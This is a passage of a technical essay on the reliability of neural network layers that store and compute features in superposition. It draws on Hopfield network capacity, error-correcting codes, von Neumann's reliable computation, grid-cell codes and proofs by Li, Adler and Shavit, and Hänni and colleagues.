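Raising the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 gives the larger group more margin. When m is much greater than k, that group's margin can be almost the whole distance between 1 and 2, about twice its margin at the midpoint. The required number of dimensions is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it falls to about a quarter. For a fixed width, the gain in features is much larger, because the number of features grows exponentially with d/k. In this limit, a width that supports 100 features at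 the midpoint supports about 100⁴, or 100 million, at the best threshold.

The threshold also matters at realistic sizes. With d = 4,000, k = 20 and m = 100,000, the exact distribution gives an average of about one wrong AND per input when the threshold is at the midpoint. Li and colleagues' formula gives about 1.59 as the best threshold for getting every output right, which lowers the average to about 0.016.

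### Why errors come in bursts

At the midpoint in this example, the average is one wrong output per input, but only about 12% of inputs produce any wrong output, and those produce about nine each.

The errors come in bursts because gates share readouts. Suppose interference raises the readout of an absent feature to 0.5. About half of the 20 active features read above 1, and adding 0.5 to any of those readouts gives a sum above 1.5. One bad readout therefore causes errors in about ten gates at once, each of which falsely turns on for a combination that includes the absent feature.

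An active feature with an unusually high readout can cause even more errors, because many more features can pair with it to produce one. If its readout is 1.2, it produces an error with every absent feature above 0.3, of which there is usually about one. If its readout is 1.3, the threshold falls to 0.2, and about 230 absent features exceed it.

Because of the same effect, the expected number of errors can grow without limit while failures become ever rarer. Ignoring smaller factors, with m = 100 million and a width of 12k·log m, halfway between the two limits for the midpoint threshold, an active feature reads at least 0.25 too high about once in 1,000 cases. When it does, about 100,000 absent features also read at least 0.25 too high, and each of them forms a wrong AND with it. That is an average of 100 errors per active feature, although 999 out of 1,000 active features cause none. As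 m grows, these bursts of errors become rarer, but their size grows faster than their frequency falls.

How much the two criteria differ depends on how many gates share a feature. Li and colleagues prove that if no two gates share a feature, both criteria require the same number of dimensions. They also examine a case in which each active feature has its own set of partners, where sharing lowers the number of dimensions required only if each feature has more partners than there are active features. A language model presumably computes only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so its errors might be less bunched than those of a layer that computes every pair.

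### Simulations and misleading averages

Li and colleagues checked the theory by simulation. They knew the exact distribution, so they did not need to construct the feature directions. For each input, they drew the length of h, the k active readouts, and the few most extreme absent ones, which is enough to tell whether any gate fails. On small networks, this shortcut agreed with simulations that built every direction. It also let them test more features than any computer could store.

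One test used k = 1,024, m = 1,024⁴ (about a trillion features), and a d 1.35 times the width that the theory predicts for the best threshold. A layer with a threshold chosen to get every output right succeeded on 3,984 of 4,096 simulated inputs, but one with the midpoint threshold succeeded on only two.

The limiting formulas give poor estimates of the width a network of this size needs. For this example, 2k·log m is about 57,000 dimensions, while the full formula, which includes log k, gives about 273,000. At that width, the simulated layer was entirely correct on only 15% of inputs, as the theory predicts. Reaching 99% takes about 1.54 times that width.

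The simulations also show how badly an average can mislead:

- **Average accuracy.** At the width of 273,000, 85% of inputs produced at least one wrong output, and the expected number was 427. But there are so many gates that the expected *fraction* of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²². Li and colleagues prove that this fraction approaches zero whenever d grows faster than k, however many features the layer stores.
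- **Average number of errors.** In the test at 1.35 times the predicted width, the simulated average was 0.063 wrong outputs per input, with a standard error of 0.011. The true value was 0.327. The sample had missed most of the rare bursts that make up the average, and its small standard error gave no sign of this.

In an extreme case with m = 1,024⁶⁴, all outputs were correct for all 4,096 simulated inputs, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The probability of any error is the relevant measure if one error ruins the whole result, but the expected number is more relevant if each error does further harm. Bursts of errors can account for most of that expected number.

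Li and colleagues suggest recording how close the worst gate comes to failing on each input. That distance varies even when no gate fails, so its distribution carries information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. Estimating failure rates in real models is difficult for the same reason, since the failures may be too rare to sample.

### How far the results extend

The theory covers one layer with random Gaussian directions and uniformly random sets of active features. The leading exponent in a single gate's error probability stays the same if the entries of the directions are, for instance, random signs instead of Gaussian. No such proof exists for the probability that all outputs are correct, because that depends on how the readouts vary together. The cases of learned directions and of features that tend to occur together remain open.

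The results also do not cover inputs chosen with knowledge of the directions. Computing pairwise AND correctly on every possible input with the midpoint threshold requires a width of order k²·log m, which is close to the width Garg and colleagues found for reading single features under the same requirement.

The activations of a real layer contain more than the features that one group of gates reads. In one extension, Li and colleagues prove that other, independent random content adds to the variance of the interference and changes nothing else in the formulas. If the gates read only a quarter of the active directions, the layer needs four times as many dimensions as it would without the other content. Counting only the features relevant to a task can therefore greatly underestimate how much of the interference budget is in use.

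The requirement of order k·log m comes from this way of storing features, not from the AND function. Li and colleagues describe a code with only 2k numbers that supports every pairwise AND. It labels the features from 1 to m and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the label of each active feature and at least one at every other label. The AND of two features is true when the polynomial's values at their labels sum to less than one half. However, the coefficients can be very large, so the margins are tiny relative to the activations, and slight noise could change the answer.

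### An older example: Hopfield networks

The difference between rare errors and no errors caused confusion about neural networks long before anyone studied superposition in language models. A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield proposed in 1982, stores patterns of +1s and −1s in the connections between its neurons. With d neurons and m patterns, the strength of the connection between two neurons is the product of their values, summed over all m patterns and divided by d. To recall a pattern, the network repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of the sum of its weighted inputs.

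When the network is in one of its stored patterns, the input to each neuron is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus interference from the other patterns. Kleinfeld (2005), in *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*, shows that for random patterns this interference is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(m/d). A bit flips when the interference opposes the correct value and exceeds the margin of 1, which happens with a probability of about exp(−d/(2m)).

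The number of patterns m that a Hopfield network can store depends on how many bits must be correct at once. A union bound over the d bits of one pattern shows that most patterns are free of errors up to about m = d/(2·log d). Keeping every pattern correct requires a bound over all dm bits, which halves the limit to d/(4·log d). McEliece, Posner and colleagues (1987) derived both limits rigorously in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*.

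Hopfield's simulations had suggested a capacity proportional to d, without the logarithm, which seemed to contradict such results. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) resolved the conflict using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. If a few wrong bits are acceptable, the network can store up to about 0.138d patterns. At that limit, about 1.5% of the bits in a recalled pattern are wrong, and this share falls very rapidly when the network stores fewer patterns.

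For d = 4,000 neurons, the three standards give very different capacities:

| Standard | Approximate number of patterns |
|---|---|
| Every stored pattern free of errors | 120 |
| Most stored patterns free of errors | 240 |
| A small share of wrong bits allowed | 550 |

A network with 200 patterns falls between the first two rows. Amit and colleagues' formula gives about 0.016 wrong bits per pattern, so almost every pattern is perfect, but the 200 patterns together contain about three wrong bits.

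Later work has barely changed the figure of 0.138. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, obtained 0.138186 by a different mathematical method. Like most such work, this calculation assumes that the patterns are independent. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, instead gave the network several noisy copies of each pattern and tested whether it could recover the originals, which it was never given. The capacity then depends on the number of copies and how closely they resemble the originals, and the predictions matched simulations with about 1,000 neurons.

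As in the layer of AND gates, the logarithm comes from requiring no errors at all. A single layer of gates can't revise its wrong outputs, but a Hopfield network feeds its outputs back in, so within its capacity it can correct some wrong bits in its starting state and settle close to the stored pattern. Above 0.138d stored patterns, Amit and colleagues found no stable state close to one of them, so recall collapses instead of gradually losing accuracy.

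## What error-correcting codes show about reliable networks

A Hopfield network can repair a damaged pattern because its stored patterns differ from one another in many places. Engineers use the same principle to send messages over noisy lines and protect data in memory chips. The theory of error-correcting codes describes how much protection a given amount of redundancy can provide.

### Codewords and the distance between them

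A code is a list of permitted patterns, or *codewords*, with one codeword for each possible message. The simplest example is the repetition code, which represents 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Only two of the eight patterns of three bits are codewords, so a receiver who gets 010 knows that noise has changed something. The receiver then decodes the pattern to the nearest codeword, 000. This fails if noise flips two bits, for example by changing 000 to 011, which is closer to 111.

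The *minimum distance* of a code is the smallest number of places in which any two codewords differ, which is three for the repetition code. Decoding to the nearest codeword corrects every error that changes fewer than half that many places. Codes made of continuous numbers work the same way, but distance is measured as ordinary length instead of the number of changed bits. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, describe each codeword as the centre of a sphere whose radius is half the minimum distance. The spheres do not overlap, so a decoder can undo any disturbance that keeps a codeword inside its own sphere.

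*Redundancy* is the amount by which the codewords are longer than the messages. The repetition code triples the length, but a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 protects four bits by adding only three. Any two of its 16 codewords differ in at least three places, so it can correct any single flipped bit. Repetition would need 12 bits to do the same. Hamming's code needs fewer because each extra bit helps protect several message bits, much as each dimension of a layer in superposition helps represent many features.

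### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The receiver of a message can usually assume that the decoder works, but in a machine made of faulty parts, the parts that correct errors are faulty too. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann asked whether such a machine could still compute reliably. He assumed that each part gives the wrong output with probability e, independently of everything else.

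Without correction, even storing one bit is difficult. If faulty parts pass a bit around a loop, and each pass flips it with probability e, the chance that it is correct after s passes is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ˢ. With e = 0.01, this falls to about 57% after 100 passes, barely better than chance. As Gács (1986) put it, information held during a computation decays, so the machine must actively maintain it.

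Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a computation and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three are, which has probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³. The voting gate can also fail. The result is then wrong if either the majority is wrong or the gate fails, but not both, so the new error rate is

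p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

Repeated voting applies this formula again and again. The table starts from an error rate of 20%.

| Rounds of voting | Perfect gates | Gates failing 1% of the time | Gates failing 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 33.1% |
| Many | 0% | 1.03% | 50% |

The error rate stops changing when p′ = p. One solution is p = ½, where the output carries no information. The others are p = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))), which exist as separate error rates only if e is below 1/6. Below that threshold, repeated voting brings any error rate under one half to roughly e + 3e². Above it, every round brings the output closer to chance.

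The limit of 1/6 applies when the three copies are independent and should all agree. Some gates in a complete machine do not receive such inputs, and von Neumann's full proof required e below 0.0073. His construction also roughly tripled the number of parts with each additional step of the computation, so a computation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

His second method, *multiplexing*, needs far fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of lines, which counts as a 1 if at least 93% of the lines are active and as a 0 if at most 7% are. Computing with two bundles can roughly double the share of wrong lines. To correct this, a *restoring* step shuffles the lines and recombines them through further gates, pushing the bundle back towards all active or all inactive. If gates fail 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines goes wrong about 3% of the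 time. With 10,000 lines, that falls to a few times in ten billion.

A network can build a restoring step from ReLUs. The function 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75) turns every readout below 0.25 into 0 and every readout above 0.75 into 1. A single ReLU with a negative bias clears small readouts but leaves present features too weak. The two-ReLU function needs two neurons per feature, but a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features. The proofs about many layers address whether a layer can correct its features while they remain in superposition.

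### How a compressed layer can be redundant

Von Neumann achieved reliability by adding extra parts. Superposition seems to do the opposite by storing, say, 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions. Because compression removes the redundancy that error correction needs, a compressed layer might seem unable to correct any errors.

The layer can be compressed relative to the full list of features and still be redundant, because only sparse patterns of features occur. A list of 100,000 features, each on or off, can take 2^100,000 forms, and telling them all apart requires 100,000 bits. If only 20 features are active at a time, about 4 × 10⁸¹ patterns remain, and 272 bits are enough to number them. Even if each of the layer's 4,000 dimensions carried a single bit, the layer would have nearly 15 times as many bits as it needs to distinguish these patterns.

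Communications engineers use codes of this form. In the sparse superposition codes that Barron and Joseph developed for noisy channels, each codeword is a sum of a few columns of a large matrix. Li and colleagues derived their exact distribution of readouts using an identity from the theory of these codes.

The example layer also has a respectable minimum distance. Replacing one active feature with another moves the activations by about √2, or 1.4. The closest pair among 100,000 random directions has an overlap of about 0.1, which reduces the distance to about 1.3. Decoding to the nearest pattern would therefore correct any disturbance smaller than about 0.67.

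Such a decoder, like those of compressed sensing, would have no interference. Interference results from reading each feature separately with a fast inner product, whereas the noise in a communications channel comes from outside.

Extra dimensions reduce readout errors, and they reduce them more when used in one wide layer than when split among smaller layers that vote. With k = 100 active features, a layer of 4,000 dimensions misreads an absent feature about once in 1,300 inputs. A majority vote among three such layers with independently chosen directions would reduce this to about once in 550,000. A single layer with the same total of 12,000 dimensions would misread the feature about once in 46 million inputs. Voting loses information because each small layer reduces its readout to yes or no, so a readout just over the threshold counts as much as one far above it.

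### Protecting graded quantities

Restoration depends on gaps between the permitted values. Averaging n noisy copies of a continuous number only divides the noise by √n, so reducing the noise a thousandfold takes a million copies. Von Neumann ran into this problem when he considered using the fraction of active lines in a bundle to represent any number between 0 and 1. He concluded that the values would look like random numbers after a moderate number of operations. He suggested allowing only a fixed set of levels and restoring each value to a nearby one.

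The same trade-off applies to features. With k = 20 and d = 4,000, an on/off feature has a margin of seven standard deviations. If the next layer had to distinguish five strengths (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the margin would shrink to 0.125, or 1.8 standard deviations, and the layer would read an absent feature as present about once in 26 inputs. Calculations for on/off features therefore overstate the reliability of any feature whose exact strength matters.

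Mammalian brains contain a code that protects a graded quantity much better than averaging does. *Grid cells*, in the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of many regularly spaced places, and the spacing differs between groups of cells. One group shows only where the animal is within one period of its grid, as a clock shows the hour but not the day, but several groups together determine the position.

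A simplified version with whole numbers shows why this corrects errors. Suppose four groups record the remainders when a position is divided by 5, 7, 8 and 9. Position 23 gives the remainders 3, 2, 7 and 5. The four remainders could distinguish 2,520 positions, but suppose the animal only visits positions 0 to 34. Two positions that shared two remainders would be at least 5 × 7 = 35 apart, so any two positions in this range differ in at least three remainders. If the third group wrongly records 4 instead of 7, position 23 still matches three of the four remainders, and no other position in this range matches more than two. The redundancy comes from using only 35 of the 2,520 possible combinations of remainders.

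In the real code, every group is slightly wrong all the time, and the decoder selects the position that best fits all of them. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) compared this grid code with an ordinary one in which each neuron has a single preferred position. They treated the brightness of each pixel in an image as a position from 0 to 255, then added noise and decoded the result 20 times in a row. Both codes had 900 neurons, divided into 18 groups in the grid code. The ordinary code left the images badly degraded, while the grid code kept them close to the originals. In their analysis, the grid code's advantage grows exponentially with the number of groups if the noise in different neurons is independent and the range of positions is much larger than the grid spacings.

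It is less certain whether the brain uses the code in this way. Wei et al. instead explain the grid spacings as an analogue of the decimal system, and an economical number system leaves little redundancy. The code also cannot correct every error. *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark* (Neuroscience News, 2015) describes recordings from mice in which grid cell errors accumulated with time and distance until the animal met a boundary. If all the groups drift together, they form a valid codeword for the wrong place, and no decoder can detect the mistake without outside information.

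Sreenivasan and Fiete's result concerned storage. Zlokapa and colleagues extended the grid code to computation in which every neuron is noisy, including those that correct errors. Each unit in their design decodes its inputs, which removes the accumulated error, then computes and encodes the result for the next unit. They proved that if random noise and the failure rate of connections are both below certain thresholds, a computation with N logic gates needs only on the order of N·log(N/ε) neurons to keep its total error probability below ε. With numbers of grid cells similar to those in the brain, these thresholds are higher than the noise levels of real neurons.

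This shows that reliable networks of noisy neurons are possible, though Zlokapa and colleagues chose the weights and some unusual neuron functions by hand. Current language models, by contrast, run on digital hardware that adds almost no random noise, so any errors they correct come mainly from interference.

### Codes that training finds by itself

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) is the best starting point for evidence on learned codes. It describes a design that computes the AND of two inputs by connecting both to the same small set of neurons, which serves as the code for that pair. Each neuron in the set adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both are present. Codes for different pairs share some neurons, but a false signal on a few shared neurons has little effect when the next layer reads the whole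 set.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, tested whether ordinary training produces such codes. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to detect whether both inputs in any of eight fixed pairs were on. The trained weights showed the predicted structure. Inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, had positive weights to the same six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs and shared only two of these neurons, so switching on both gave a false signal much weaker than the signal from a real pair.

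Training also produced neurons that count as evidence *against* a pair, a second safeguard that the simple design lacks. One of them responds strongly to inputs 3 and 4 together and cancels their false signal. It barely responds to the true pair, 3 and 11, because its weights for those two inputs have opposite signs. The structure was regular enough for Adler and colleagues to recover the hidden formula from the first layer's weights alone, almost without error whenever a network had enough training data to learn its task well.

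The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so each pair could have had its own neuron, with no overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produced overlapping codes because far more arrangements with overlap solve the task, which makes them easier to find. They have not proved this, but if they are right, the spread-out codes result from how training searches and are not evidence that it selects for protection against errors.

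A network also has limited room for these codes. In networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, trained on formulas whose clauses each combined four inputs, errors began to appear once there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a lack of room for codes with little overlap, and the networks did not learn another way to solve the task. These were small networks with one hidden layer, and the results concern how they separate signals. Full error correction would also require a step that restores a disturbed pattern for later layers to use.

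### Why training might favour error correction

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect such steps. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all models according to how well they fit the data. A model gains weight if many slightly altered versions of it fit almost equally well. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, measures this with a number called the *learning coefficient*. If two models fit equally well, the learner comes to favour the one with the lower coefficient, along with its close variants.

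The essay *Simple versus Short* applies this to computer programs run on a machine that misreads a symbol with small probability h. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the output's error rate is proportional to h. If the program can recover from one misreading, it takes at least two to spoil the output, so the error rate is proportional to h², as in majority voting. For h = 0.01, these rates are roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. With some symbols misread, the error-correcting program fits the data better than the other program does, so its learning coefficient can be lower. Between two programs of equal length that fit equally well when read correctly, the Bayesian learner may therefore prefer the one that corrects its errors.

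This result may not carry over to language models, for two reasons. First, gradient-based training is not Bayesian learning, and the essay states that nobody knows whether training has the same bias. Second, the errors differ, since a misread symbol corresponds to a changed weight and not to interference from other features. The second difference may matter less, because a slight change to a readout's weights adds a small unwanted amount to its value, just as interference does, so a wide margin protects against both.

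The essay proposes the "backup heads" of transformers as a possible example of error correction in real models. These components take over when another component stops working, so they provide redundancy against the loss of a part. Perturbation tests are more directly relevant to interference because they disturb a model's activations and track whether later layers undo the change.

### Where the analogy breaks down

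Von Neumann assumed that faults occur at random, but interference is a fixed function of the input, so three identical copies of a network would all make the same error and a majority vote would not correct it. Redundancy helps only if the copies represent the features differently.

Even different copies may fail together. If three copies each err independently on one in 1,000 inputs, their majority vote errs on about one in 330,000. If a tenth of each copy's errors affect all three at once, the majority vote errs on about one in 10,000, and a better voting rule cannot help. Von Neumann called independent faults with a constant probability an unrealistic assumption, and he shuffled the lines in each bundle to keep their errors from becoming related. A later step that took a vote among the AND gates of Li and colleagues would have the same problem, because it would count one bad readout as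 many separate pieces of evidence.

A third difference is that engineers choose codewords to be far apart, while a network learns its feature directions by reducing an average loss. Confusing two rare features hardly affects that average, so training does little to separate them, even if the confusion would be serious. The minimum distance of a learned code could therefore be much smaller than one would expect from its typical distance.

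The gap between typical and worst cases is widest when someone causes the errors on purpose. In the example layer with 20 active features, the activation vector is about 4.5 long. A disturbance of the same length in a random direction typically changes a readout by 0.07, and the readout would misfire only about once in 3.4 million inputs. But a disturbance of length 0.5 aimed along a feature's direction uses up that feature's entire interference budget. A better decoder would help only slightly, because an aimed disturbance of about 0.67 can move the activations midway between the two closest patterns, where no decoder can reliably tell them apart. Attackers usually control a model's input and not its activations, so the danger depends on how large an aimed disturbance they can produce with a small change to the input.

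## Proofs about computing over many layers

A layer that only stores features has to tolerate interference once, but each layer of a deep network computes new features from noisy readouts and passes the results, including any errors, to the next layer. Unlike storage, computation therefore needs enough weights to specify the new features and some way to keep errors from growing with depth. The number of features that a layer of width d can store grows exponentially with d, but the limit is about d² when the layer has to compute an arbitrary set of new features and pass them on.

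### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network can compute the AND of every pair of m on/off features. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which takes about five billion neurons for m = 100,000.

Their *universal AND* construction shares neurons among pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
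2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose the layer has 4,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. Each feature then reaches about 400 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 40. If only features A and B are active, all 40 neurons they share output 1, so the average output of those neurons is 1. If A is active together with two features other than B, each of those two reaches about a tenth of the shared neurons, so the average is about 0.2. If three features are active and neither A nor B is among them, the average is about 0.03. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates the first case from the other two.

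The example fails when 20 features are active. If A is one of them and B is not, the other 19 raise the average to about 1.9. Sparser connections would reduce this interference, but each pair would then share fewer neurons, and an average over very few neurons is unreliable. The proof balances the two by setting the connection probability at log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons. A width of order log⁸m/ε² is then enough for a fixed number of active features and a permitted error ε.

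The width grows very slowly with m, but the logarithmic factors are large at realistic sizes. For m = 100,000, log⁴m is about 17,600, so each pair would need more shared neurons than the example layer has in total. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, log⁸m is about 25 billion (with logarithms to base 2). The theorem describes how the width grows but gives little information about any particular network.

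It also assumes that each input feature arrives on its own line. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer has to read them with interference, and the width in the theorem rises to order √m/ε², up to logarithms. (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3).)

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random normal weights and no bias also makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout for "A and B" adds the activations of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign, subtracts the activations of the others, and rescales the result. Researchers who find a direction for "A and B" in a model's activations therefore cannot conclude from that alone that training put it there, or that any later layer uses it.

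### Rounding neurons instead of features

These ANDs are readable, but each readout has a small error that a second layer would build on. How much this matters depends on the margin. Hänni and colleagues give an example with no margin, in which the inputs are the points of a square. One feature is present in the right half and the other in the top half. A threshold can read either feature perfectly. But no single layer can make their AND readable with a threshold, because points on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor.

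With a margin, a layer can compute the AND, but the errors may still grow exponentially over many layers unless something removes them. A layer in superposition has too few neurons to restore each feature separately, so Hänni and colleagues round the neurons' activations instead.

Their correction layer gives each feature a new random code, with an entry of +1, −1 or 0 for each neuron. An entry is nonzero with probability 1/√(dk), so each feature uses about √(d/k) neurons. The layer reads all m features, with interference, and writes the sum of their codes. Reading and writing are both linear, so they combine into a single d × d matrix, and the layer never holds the m readouts.

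Without interference, the value of every neuron would now be a whole number, usually 0. The layer therefore rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase-shaped function made of ReLUs. This removes any error smaller than 1/3. The remaining errors are interference of order √(k/d) from overlap among the new codes, as in ordinary storage, and occasional mistakes at neurons shared by three or more active features.

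The limit on m comes from the errors that each neuron collects before rounding. About m/√(dk) features have a nonzero entry for a given neuron, and the neuron adds up the readout errors of all of them, active or not. If each error is about √(k/d) in size and the signs are random, the total is about

√(k/d) · √(m/√(dk)) = √m · k^(1/4) / d^(3/4)

This is small only if m is well below d^1.5/√k. A layer of width d can therefore clean up about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on k.

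The main result is that a network alternating AND layers with correction layers can emulate any circuit with m logic gates per layer, as long as at most k gates are active in any layer. The network has width of order m^(2/3)·k², up to logarithmic factors, and twice as many layers as the circuit, whose depth can be any fixed power of m. It is correct on all but a fraction of inputs that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m.

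The example layer, with d = 4,000, m = 100,000 and k = 20, is far outside the range where this works. Each neuron would collect about 350 readout errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.07. Their sum would typically be about 1.3, four times what the rounding step can tolerate. The factor k² also rules out any saving at this size. Even without the constants and logarithms, m^(2/3)·k² is smaller than m only if m exceeds k⁶, which is 64 million for k = 20.

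The proofs also vary in completeness. The appendix works out the correction layer in some detail, but the theorem about deep circuits has only a proof sketch. The argument for the AND layer requires splitting an arbitrary set of gates into balanced groups, which the paper asserts is possible without proving it. One lemma about an alternative AND layer is still in note form, with a reminder to check whether a bound is correct. The paper clearly explains the exponent of 1.5, but the full theorem is less well established than the results on storage.

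### A limit from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit instead asked how small a network could be. Their lower bound comes from counting the different tasks the network must be able to perform, and it uses no geometry.

Suppose a network architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, given suitable weights. The same m′ ANDs can be ordered in m′! ways, and each order is a different function. Different functions need different weights, so the weights need at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′·log m′. A network of width d with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has about d² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order √(m′·log m′), so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features.

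For example, a single layer with d = 4,000 has 16 million weights. At 8 bits each, they hold 128 million bits, enough to specify an ordered list of about six million ANDs. When used only for storage, the same 4,000 dimensions have room for about 2 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions.

Allowing errors barely weakens the bound. Adler and Shavit treat the functions as codewords and keep only a set that differ from one another on many inputs. A network that computes one of them with some errors is still closer to that function than to any other in the set, so its weights must still identify the function. The bound holds, up to a constant factor, for any fixed error rate below one half on m′ test inputs, each of which should turn on exactly one AND.

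The bound applies to an architecture that must handle the whole family of tasks. It does not rule out a much smaller network for one task with a regular structure. Adler and Shavit suggest how a similar argument might cover language models, but that argument would require a proof that training on differently shuffled versions of a text produces sufficiently different functions.

### A construction whose errors do not accumulate

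Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly reaches this limit. If at most two inputs are active, it computes any list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons, a factor of √(log m′) above the lower bound. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

The method depends on how many ANDs each input takes part in. If each input takes part in only a few, the network uses the design described earlier, in which each AND has its own small set of neurons. In that design, an input that takes part in many ANDs would connect to a large share of the layer, and two such inputs would share many neurons by chance, even if no AND combines them. The method therefore changes at m′^(1/4) ANDs per input, where chance overlaps are still only of order log m′ neurons. Above that threshold, each input gets a single random set of neurons, which all its ANDs share, as in the universal AND. ANDs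 that combine a rarely used input with a heavily used one need a mixture of both methods, plus a special neuron that shuts down part of the network when two of the most heavily used inputs are active together.

After each AND step, the network recodes its results and restores every neuron to exactly 0 or 1. A two-ReLU restoring function like the one described earlier removes any error smaller than 1/4. Adler and Shavit proved that the noise stays below that limit, so the next step starts with no error.

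A small probability of failure also does not build up with depth. The randomly drawn codes might fail on some inputs, but with at most two active inputs there are few enough combinations to test them all. If any combination fails, the builder draws new codes and repeats the test. The finished network is correct on every permitted input, so any number of these steps can follow one another.

This reliability requires a much wider network when more features are active. For k active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log m, and for k = 20, k·2ᵏ alone is about 21 million. Exact computation with no accumulated error is therefore possible in superposition, but with this proof's construction it is practical only for extremely sparse features.

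### Why the published widths differ

The two papers seem at first to contradict each other. With m = 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the universal AND computes the AND of every pair with a width of √m = 100, but Adler and Shavit's lower bound for 50 million ANDs is about 7,000.

Shi and colleagues trace the difference to the tasks. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, so the weights do not have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Adler and Shavit's network must be able to compute any list of ANDs in any order, and specifying the list takes up most of its weights. The two results also differ in what they count as part of the network. In the universal AND, an observer who knows the weights can read each AND with a suitable vector, and the millions of readout vectors are not counted. Adler and Shavit's network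 has to encode its results in a form that the next layer can use.

| Result | Task | Active features | Correct on | Width, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, universal AND | All pairs of m features, inputs in superposition | Any fixed k | Every permitted input | √m, up to logarithms |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits | Any circuit with m gates per layer | At most k per layer | All but a negligible fraction | m^(2/3)·k², up to logarithms |
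| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | 2 | More than half of the test inputs | At least √(m′·log m′) |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | 2 | Every permitted input | √m′·log m′ |

The second and fourth rows are the most similar, since both describe networks that can compute over many layers. Adler and Shavit's construction is narrower for two active features, but its width grows exponentially with k, while the width of Hänni and colleagues' construction grows with k².

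### Packing small networks into a large one

Logic gates are a special case, because a network can round their values to 0 or 1. A more general construction packs T small networks, or circuits, into one large one. Each circuit has w neurons per layer and can compute anything that a network of that size can. The large network has the same number of layers but only d neurons in each, fewer than the circuits' combined Tw. Only z circuits are active on any one input, and all neurons of the inactive circuits should be at zero.

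Each circuit neuron has S copies in the large network, and the next layer recovers its value by averaging them. An allocation scheme based on prime numbers spreads the copies evenly and guarantees that two neurons from different circuits share at most one network neuron. The large network's weights are the sum of the weights of all T circuits, after each circuit's weights are rewritten for its copies. Sharing neurons between circuits introduces three sources of error.

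*Overlap error* is the activity a circuit picks up from another active circuit through a shared neuron. The first neurons of all circuits share one block of d/w network neurons, the second neurons share another, and so on. Within a block, two circuits have copies on the same neuron with probability of about S²w/d. When they do, averaging over S copies divides the unwanted value by S. Each active circuit therefore contributes a mean squared error of (1/S²)·(S²w/d) = w/d, and with z active circuits the error is of order √(zw/d). This is the same as the interference from zw active features in ordinary storage.

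*Propagation error* comes from errors in the previous layer. After layer 1, every inactive circuit contains a small overlap error instead of zeros. Layer 2 then applies the weights of all T circuits, because a circuit's weights do not vanish when the circuit is inactive. Each inactive circuit converts its error into a small output, and some of this lands on neurons that an active circuit uses. Overlap reduces each contribution by a factor of √(w/d), but there are about T of them, so their total is of order

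√(Tw/d) · √(zw/d) = (w/d)·√(zT)

Since Tw is greater than d, this propagated error is larger than the overlap error that caused it. It first appears in layer 2, because layer 1 has no earlier errors to propagate. Small experimental networks with a single computing layer therefore don't have the largest source of error.

The last source of error is a *wrong ReLU state*, in which interference turns a neuron on when it should be off, or off when it should be on. A neuron that wrongly turns on outputs less than the interference, because part of the interference cancels a negative input, and a neuron that wrongly turns off loses a value smaller than the interference. Wrong states therefore add nothing significant, since the estimates for the other two errors already include the full interference in both cases.

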